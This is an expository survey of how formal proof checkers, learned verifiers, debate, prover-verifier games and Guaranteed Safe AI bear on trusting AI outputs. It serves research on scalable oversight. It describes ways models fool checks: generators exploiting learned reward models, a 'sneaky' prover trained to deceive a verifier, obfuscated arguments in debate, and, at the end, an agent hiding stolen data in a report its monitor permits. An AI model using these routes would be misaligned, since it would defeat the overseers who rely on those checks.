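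These gains are small, and it is unclear how much of them comes from locating errors, because a correct tactic in a failed proof gets almost the same credit as a wrong one (see the table above). When Kim and Yun gave correct and wrong tactics in failed proofs the same penalty, the miniF2F result rose slightly with 32 attempts, from 57.1% to 57.7%, and fell slightly with 64, from 59.2% to 58.7%. ProofNet results fell by about a point. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving extra weight to the first token of each tactic. Spreading the same step credit over all of a tactic's tokens gave lower scores on both benchmarks.

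An error-free report on a tactic also guarantees less than the kernel's acceptance of a finished proof. It means only that Lean could carry out the tactic, which may still have replaced a provable goal with an unprovable one, for example by applying a theorem whose conditions don't hold. Lean's step reports therefore don't measure progress, and the method has no critic to estimate it. Kim and Yun also did not compare the method with a learned PRM.

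The time allowed for checking also affects what the generator learns. Lean had 15 seconds to check each proof, so a valid proof that took longer received no success reward. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, but limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30. Kim and Yun think the shorter limits encouraged concise proofs that were less likely to contain errors.

A misleading step reward can make the trained generator worse, but it can't make an invalid proof valid. So as long as a strict checker verifies the finished proof, the training method isn't part of the proof's trusted base.

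### Learned verifiers trained on formally checked labels

A formal checker can label training data for a learned verifier. FoVer, one such method, uses a logic solver and the proof assistant Isabelle to check the steps of solutions to formal logic and theorem-proving tasks. The resulting labels train a PRM that can then score reasoning in ordinary language.

A formal checker can decide whether a step follows, unlike sampled continuations or a stronger model, and it can label as many steps as the developer has computing time for. The labels are right only if the checker is sound and the developer has set up each task correctly.

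The PRM scores new solutions without any of these programs, which makes it fast and widely applicable. But its score is a trained model's prediction and has no formal guarantee, so the PRM can accept a wrong step even if every label in its training data was right.

The main difficulty is that formal tools can label only tasks they can parse, and developers could use the tools directly on those tasks. The PRM is most useful on other tasks, where its accuracy depends on how well it generalises from formal logic to, say, a written argument in geometry. Developers have to measure this with labels from another source, such as people. A generator trained against the PRM can also learn to produce unusual wrong answers that the PRM accepts because the checked examples never covered them.

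FoVer provides better evidence for trusting a learned verifier, but the verifier must still be trusted unless a proof kernel makes the final decision.

### Translating and checking an informal solution step by step

Some systems keep the solution in ordinary language and translate its steps for a formal checker. *Safe* turns the claim in each step into a Lean theorem, which a prover then tries to prove. *HERMES* uses Lean while the model is still reasoning, so the model can use the result in later steps. *VeriCoT* translates steps into a simpler logic, and a solver checks whether each one follows from earlier steps or from premises found in a source text or in common knowledge. It can therefore be used on legal and medical questions too, but a language model has to find the premises, and the solver doesn't check that they are true.

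All of these methods can give a precise reason for doubting a step. But a step that fails may still be correct, because the translation may be unfaithful or the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists. A proof of the step's negation is much stronger evidence of an error, provided the translation is faithful.

#### When every step passes and the proof is still wrong

Checking each step separately can miss a mistake in how the steps connect. A translator could turn each step of the flawed solution to the odd-numbers problem into a true Lean theorem, and the kernel would rightly accept them all. The solution would still be wrong, because it uses the same *k* for two different odd numbers.

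To catch this mistake, the system has to combine the checked steps and try to prove the original claim for any two odd numbers, *m* and *n*. That proof would fail because the algebra covers only *m* = *n*. Stepwise checking therefore guarantees the whole solution only if the checker also verifies that each step uses the same objects and assumptions as the steps it relies on, and that the last step is the intended claim.

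#### What does an unchecked step do to the guarantee?

*Coverage* is the share of steps that a system manages to translate and check. High coverage of individual steps can still leave most solutions incomplete. If each step has a 90% chance of being covered and the chances are independent, only 35% of ten-step solutions and 12% of 20-step solutions are covered completely. Translation errors accumulate in the same way. If each translation is faithful with probability 97%, all ten are faithful only 74% of the time. (These rates are invented.)

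If one necessary step is unchecked, the formal result is at best conditional. Suppose steps 1 to 3 are proved, step 4 is not, and steps 5 to 10 are proved assuming step 4. The system has shown that the answer is right if step 4 is right. Step 4 acts as an extra axiom, and anyone who accepts the answer has to trust whatever supports that step, which may be a PRM's score.

Checking the other nine steps can still be useful. If each of the ten steps has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the solution has an 18% chance of containing an error. Perfect checks on nine steps reduce this to 2%. In practice the reduction may be much smaller, because a step that is hard to translate may also be more likely to be wrong.

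How the system handles steps it can't translate also matters. If it accepts them, a generator trained against it can earn rewards by putting weak reasoning into vague sentences. If it rejects them, it also rejects many good solutions. It can instead state the unproved steps as conditions of the result, so that a reader knows what else to check.

### Where a bad learned score can do harm

The table gives the trusted base of an accepted result for each design. The first three rows assume a strict final check like the ones Lean's manual recommends for proofs that may be malicious.

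| Design | Guide | Judge | Trusted base | Effect of a bad learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Learned actor and critic | Lean's kernel | Kernel, axioms, formal statement and harness | Lost time or no proof |
| Reward-Oracle MCTS | Learned critic and compiler results | Lean's kernel, with an audit of axioms | The same | Lost time or no proof |
| Step rewards from Lean | Generator trained on Lean's step reports | Lean's kernel | The same | No learned scores; a misleading step report can weaken the generator |
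| FoVer, used alone | Trained PRM | The same PRM | The whole PRM, its threshold, and its ability to generalise to new reasoning | False result |
| Stepwise checking (Safe, HERMES, VeriCoT) | Generator, sometimes with feedback from checks | Formal checker for translated steps, often a model for the rest | The formal checker, the translations, the links between steps, and every unchecked step | False result if the score decides on a translation or an unchecked step |

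If a learned judge approves the formal statement in any of the first three designs, that judge joins the trusted base too.

### From one theorem to a whole system

A formal check may cover some layers of a computer system better than others. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project in which one researcher directed AI agents for five weeks. The agents produced application code, a verified compiler and a small processor, and nobody reviewed the proofs by hand.

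Lean's kernel checked the proofs down to the design files that the Lean programs produced. Beyond that point, other tools compared successive versions of the hardware design, because no general program existed for importing the hardware language into Lean. Only 288 (31.9%) of the 902 one-bit storage elements in the processor design first submitted for manufacture came from kernel-checked Lean files. The other 614 came from hardware code that agents had written directly.

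Hickey leaves it to people to decide what they want and to read what the system proved. To make the reading easier, the agents restate each main result in simpler terms, and the kernel checks that the original theorem implies the restatement. The restatement may be weaker than the theorem, but a reader who understands it will never take it to claim more than the system proved. The project allows conditional results only if every unproved assumption appears in the theorem itself.

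AI agents can now write proofs about much larger systems. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that agents from Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code wrote more than three million lines of Lean proof about the messaging service Signal. The proofs cover Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the level of machine instructions.

#### Verifying the xv6 operating system

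Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq code, or about 240 lines for each of the 6,657 lines of C and assembly in the core of xv6. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the proof method.

The agents, running in Claude Code, helped write the proofs and the intermediate specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and were heavily involved in the layers between the hardware and the final theorem. Together, their prompts were about three times as long as the paper. They didn't have to inspect the proofs, because Rocq checks that they prove the theorem.

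The main theorem implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system may output only `hello world`, apart from the normal prompts and certain listed errors. To prove this, the agents had to deal with several processors running at once, interrupts, disk access and power failures, because a bug in handling any of them could lead to forbidden output. The theorem also covers several other commands, as well as files that must survive a restart.

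The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled system and its initial disk. Nobody therefore has to trust the C compiler or the other programs that built xv6, which many proofs about source code leave in the trusted base. The AI agents aren't in it either. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still trust:

- Rocq's proof checker
- the Sail model, an existing formal description of how a RISC-V processor executes instructions
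- their own model of the rest of the computer, including shared memory, devices and power failures
- the top-level theorem, which has to be a meaningful statement of what they want.

The models contain assumptions about real machines. One is that a processor doesn't reorder memory operations more freely than the model allows. Another is that a disk writes each sector either completely or not at all, even if the power fails. If a machine breaks one of these assumptions, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

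Proving the theorem also tested parts of this trusted base. The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. It also found one bug in the Sail model and another in the tool that translates the model into Lean. Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected the Sail model before using it, but a hardware description can contain other errors that no proof exposes.

They have also moved the whole development from Rocq to Lean. This offers some protection against soundness bugs in Rocq, but not against a mistake that both versions share, such as a wrong description of the disk.

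The theorem limits what the system may output, but a machine that never output anything would also satisfy it. The researchers therefore point to a simple test, running xv6 in an emulator and watching it respond. The proof also doesn't establish that every process keeps making progress, or that one process can't leak data to another.

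## What can be trusted when a claim cannot be formalised?

The xv6 theorem limits which characters a computer may output, and a formal language can describe characters exactly. But nobody has agreed on a formal statement of "this product infringes the patent" or "this patient has pneumonia", let alone "this experiment is worth running" or "this AI system is safe". A proof checker can help with only part of the reasoning behind such claims.

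### Proving the step from premises to conclusion

In *partial formalisation*, a kernel checks that a conclusion follows from certain premises, while the premises themselves come from people, measurements or models. Here is a deliberately oversimplified medical example:

```lean
theorem ann_needs_penicillin {Patient : Type}
    (Strep Allergic NeedsPenicillin : Patient → Prop)
    (guideline : ∀ p, Strep p → ¬ Allergic p → NeedsPenicillin p)
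    (ann : Patient) (swab : Strep ann) (record : ¬ Allergic ann) :
    NeedsPenicillin ann :=
  guideline ann swab record
```

Doctors wrote the guideline, which covers every patient with a strep infection and no allergy. A laboratory test supplies `swab`, the premise that Ann has the infection. `record`, the premise that she has no allergy, might come from a language model that read her medical history. The proof applies the guideline to Ann, and the kernel accepts it. The kernel would accept the same proof whatever `Strep` meant.

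Lean's list of axioms for this theorem is empty because the premises are hypotheses, not axioms. The list therefore doesn't show that the conclusion depends on a model's reading of a medical history. To see that, a reader has to read the hypotheses, just like the rest of a formal statement.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the swab is wrong 5% of the time, the model's reading is wrong 3% of the time, and the guideline is wrong for 2% of patients like Ann. The chance that at least one premise is wrong is at most 10%, whether or not the errors are independent. The kernel removes only the risk of a mistake in the logic. That risk is tiny in a one-step argument, though it could be substantial in one that combines hundreds of rules.

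Medicine and law also pose a difficulty that mathematics doesn't, because new facts can overturn a conclusion. A mathematical proof stays valid when someone adds more facts, but a doctor who learns that Ann takes a drug that interacts badly with penicillin will change the prescription. Lean still proves that she needs penicillin when that fact is added to the theorem as another hypothesis. The fault is in the guideline, which is written as a rule for all patients. The people who write it can include the exceptions they know about, but no proof can show that they have thought of them all.

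### A patent claim in Lean

*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) applies partial formalisation to patents. A patent claim describes an invention as a list of elements, and a product infringes only if it has every element or an equivalent. Its pipeline estimates how much of a claim a product covers.

A language model splits the claim into elements and records which elements depend on which. A scoring program then compares each element with passages from the product's documentation, combining a count of shared words with a learned measure of similarity in meaning. The element's score, between 0 and 1, is that of its best match. Lean does the remaining calculation. An element keeps its score if every element it depends on has kept a score of at least 0.65; otherwise its score becomes zero. Coverage is the weighted average of the resulting scores.

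Koomullil illustrates this with the first three elements of a claim about computer memory. Each element depends on the one above it:

| Element | Weight | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| A printed circuit board | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Memory devices mounted on the board | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| The devices' organisation into a number of "ranks" | 2.0 | 0.82 |

All three keep their scores, so coverage is (0.27 + 0.87 + 1.64) / 3.3, or 84.2%. The pipeline produces a certificate that the calculation follows the definitions, and Lean's kernel checks the certificate.

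The result can depend heavily on one learned score. If the scoring program had given the memory devices 0.65, coverage would have been 77.6%. At 0.64, the ranks drop to zero and coverage falls to 27.6%. The kernel would accept a certificate for either coverage figure.

Most of what a lawyer would dispute is in the inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The list of elements and their dependencies | A language model or an expert |
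| The match scores | A learned similarity measure and word counts |
| The meaning of disputed terms in the claim | A reading that the user supplies |
| The weights | Koomullil's reading of patent law, not yet tested against court decisions |
| What the patent's owner gave up while applying for it | A language model in the prototype |

Coverage of the full 15-element claim was 82.3% under one reading of the terms. Under another reading, the score for the ranks was only 0.58, which reduced the scores of three later elements to zero.

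The learned inputs matter even more when a product has a substitute for a claimed element. Under the *doctrine of equivalents*, a substitute can infringe if it performs substantially the same function in the same way with the same result. In another of Koomullil's examples, about a signal filter, the similarity scores for function and result pass the threshold of 0.45, but the score for "way" is 0.38, so the substitute doesn't count and coverage is 28.3%. If the "way" score had been 0.60, coverage would have been 68.3%. The certificate proves that 0.38 is less than 0.45, but it can't show that 0.38 is a good measure of what a court means by "the same way".

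Koomullil says this explicitly, comparing the system to a verified calculator, which gets the arithmetic right whatever figures the user enters. The formal part is also less complete than the title suggests. Lean has verified the program that generates coverage certificates, but most of the theorems about the other kinds of analysis are informal sketches. The examples are invented, so there are no court rulings to compare them with. Because the law requires every element to be met, 84.2% coverage doesn't mean an 84.2% chance of infringement.

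A weighted average is easy to compute correctly without a proof assistant. The list of inputs is probably the more useful result, since a lawyer can use it to see which judgements to check.

### How good are learned judgements of research?

A model's judgement is hard to measure when no answer key exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers as a substitute. It tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research such a researcher would prefer.

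Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each question's proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident about both scores and the scores differed by at least two points.

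The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance, and no other model did better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time, but they think future models could match that rate. Fable 5 already agreed with the researcher on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

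Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the research question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

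The human figure measures agreement between researchers, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see who was right. It also applies only to pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear preference. Across all comparisons between proposals for the same question, researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to chance. Discussion didn't raise that figure (it was 49% afterwards), but it raised agreement with strongly confident judgements from 59% to 68%. So for most pairs of proposals, there may be no expert consensus for a model to match.

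Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. It measured how much computation a model needed to match the best human expert's result on that task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The two benchmarks test different skills and mostly different models, so they don't isolate the effect of having a measurable outcome. But they show that a good record on measurable research is weak evidence of good judgement about research that nobody can score.

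#### Training against such a judge

Suppose a developer trained a model to write proposals that Fable 5 prefers. The model could raise its score without improving the proposals by echoing the research question, which judges overvalue. In the earlier experiments, training on medical and science questions led to the same divergence between score and quality, and an independent panel of models detected it. For research proposals, even a panel of people would often disagree.

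In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that something similar has happened in a released model, GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a controlled test. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, concludes that an automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation" and adds a form of peer review that also considers the artifacts behind each paper. The research that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to see includes benchmarks for reward models on tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

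### Debate: two strong models and a weaker judge

Another approach keeps a judge that people already trust, even if it is weaker than the models it judges, and makes the judge's task easier. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers while a person decides who wins. Each copy is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

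The theory behind this comes from computational complexity. For example, one sequence of moves can't prove to a judge that White can force a win from some position in a board game, because Black might have played differently. But if two perfect players argue the point by playing the game out, the judge only has to recognise who won. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge limited to fast computations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE by watching an ideal debate. The same judge reading a single argument can settle only questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

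The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes about the final step. Real debaters have limited abilities, which makes *obfuscated arguments* possible. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 1,000-step argument with exactly one wrong step, and neither debater can tell which it is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can only challenge a step at random, and 999 times in 1,000 the judge will find nothing wrong with that step.

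*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses part of this problem. It considers questions that a known procedure could answer in *T* steps, some of which call for a human judgement. One debater commits to a full record of the procedure, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The paper proves that an honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps, only slightly more than the procedure itself, even against an opponent with far more computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgements does not grow with *T*.

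This requires a procedure that the honest debater can actually carry out, and a person who judges single steps reliably. Many legal and scientific arguments don't break down that way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, relaxes the need for an explicit procedure. It assumes instead that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. An argument with a single fatal flaw hidden among 1,000 steps isn't stable.

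Experiments have mostly used questions with known answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Selecting the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. But the judges had some reliable evidence, because the debaters could quote the story and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it. Judges would have few such quotations in a debate about whether a research direction is promising.

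Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate consistently beat using a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but results were mixed otherwise. A developer therefore can't assume that debate helps when everyone has the same facts and the difficulty is how to weigh them.

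### Prover-verifier games

Unlike debate, a *prover-verifier game* also trains the judge. A powerful, untrusted model (the prover) tries to convince a weaker one (the verifier) of an answer, and the verifier is rewarded for being right.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) introduced the idea. If the verifier commits to its rules for accepting arguments before the prover chooses an argument, the best rules are those that a prover can satisfy for true claims and never for false ones, so the verifier learns such rules if training finds its best strategy. This result assumes that suitable rules exist and that a model as weak as the verifier can apply them. Both assumptions hold for formal proofs, where the kernel is the verifier. Nobody knows whether they both hold for a diagnosis or a legal argument.

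Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of the game on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept and a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions that it would accept. Between rounds, they retrained the verifier on solutions from both. Over time, the sneaky prover found it harder to fool the verifier. People working under time limits became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover's clearer solutions were also less often correct than those of a prover trained only to get the right answer.

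The sneaky prover produces better attacks than the adversary described earlier, which could only rewrite single steps. But the game needs an answer key to decide which prover was right and to train the verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2 replaced the key with experts' grades and a model that checks critiques, which is possible because mathematicians largely agree about proofs. The safety researchers in TASTE agreed far less often. If a developer used their preferences as the key, the verifier would learn which arguments appeal to those researchers, and a prover could learn to produce those arguments.

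### Guaranteed Safe AI

The claim that an AI system is safe combines all these difficulties, since it concerns the physical world, human values and a system that may look for gaps in the check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a form of partial formalisation for it. It has three components:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world
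- a *specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how the grid responds to switching, weather and demand. The specification might require voltages to stay within limits, and the verifier would prove that the controller keeps them there. Because demand is uncertain, the guarantee could be probabilistic, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of a blackout per year.

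#### Can anyone certify the world model?

The main objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world, not the world itself. Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complicated to model with the precision a proof needs. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never produce anything harmful, for instance, someone would have to describe formally how any DNA sequence might affect a human body and measure the starting conditions accurately.

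A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *ε* be the proved bound on the chance of harm if the world model is adequate, and let *δ* be the chance that it isn't. Then

chance of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*

If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is 1%, the bound is about 1%. Proving an *ε* a thousand times smaller would still leave the bound at about 1%. The kernel can certify *ε*, but *δ* is a judgement about the world, and for a new kind of AI system there may be little data to base it on.

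Dalrymple and colleagues accept that no world model is exactly right, but they argue that it only needs to cover what can really happen. An engineer who doesn't know how strong the wind will be can prove that a bridge stands in any wind up to some limit. Similarly, a world model can allow a range of outcomes wherever the science is uncertain. This lowers *δ*, but the verifier then has to reject every plan that would be unsafe in any of the permitted outcomes, including many that would have been safe in practice.

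Another advantage of an explicit model is that experts can read it, dispute it and compare it with observations. Ordinary testing also depends on assumptions about the world, mainly that the system will face situations like those in the tests, but these assumptions often go unstated.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues explored a way to avoid relying on one theory of the world. Their system keeps many theories, weighted by how well they fit the data, and judges each action using plausible theories that predict a high risk of harm from it. They prove bounds on the probability of harm, provided that the true theory is among those the system considers. This requires less than knowing which theory is true, but it is still an assumption about the world that no kernel can check.

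The reply is convincing for a power grid or a bridge, where the world to be modelled is narrow and measured, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people. A model of the world broad enough to cover everything people might do with the assistant's answers would include some possible harmful outcome after almost any answer, so the verifier would reject nearly everything.

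#### Where the proposal stands in 2026

The verifier has advanced the most. AI agents now write the millions of lines of proof that made such projects look impractical in 2024, as the work on xv6 and Signal shows. In late 2025, ARIA, a British government research agency where Dalrymple directs a programme on these ideas, dropped a plan to fund a new organisation to build specialised AI for the task because it expected ordinary frontier models to become capable enough. It decided to put more effort into tools for writing world models, specifications and certificates.

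Current projects keep *δ* small by describing only a small part of the world. The xv6 proof needs models of a processor, memory and a disk. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes even less, for AI agents that test websites for weaknesses. Its formal contract states which sites an agent may contact, what it may do there and where it may send its findings, and a monitor blocks everything else. A theorem checked in Lean guarantees that the agent's recorded actions obey the contract, even if an attacker controls the model.

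That theorem assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor receives an accurate description of each action. Lean checks neither assumption. The guarantee also doesn't cover the contents of a permitted message, so an agent could hide stolen data in a report it is allowed to send.
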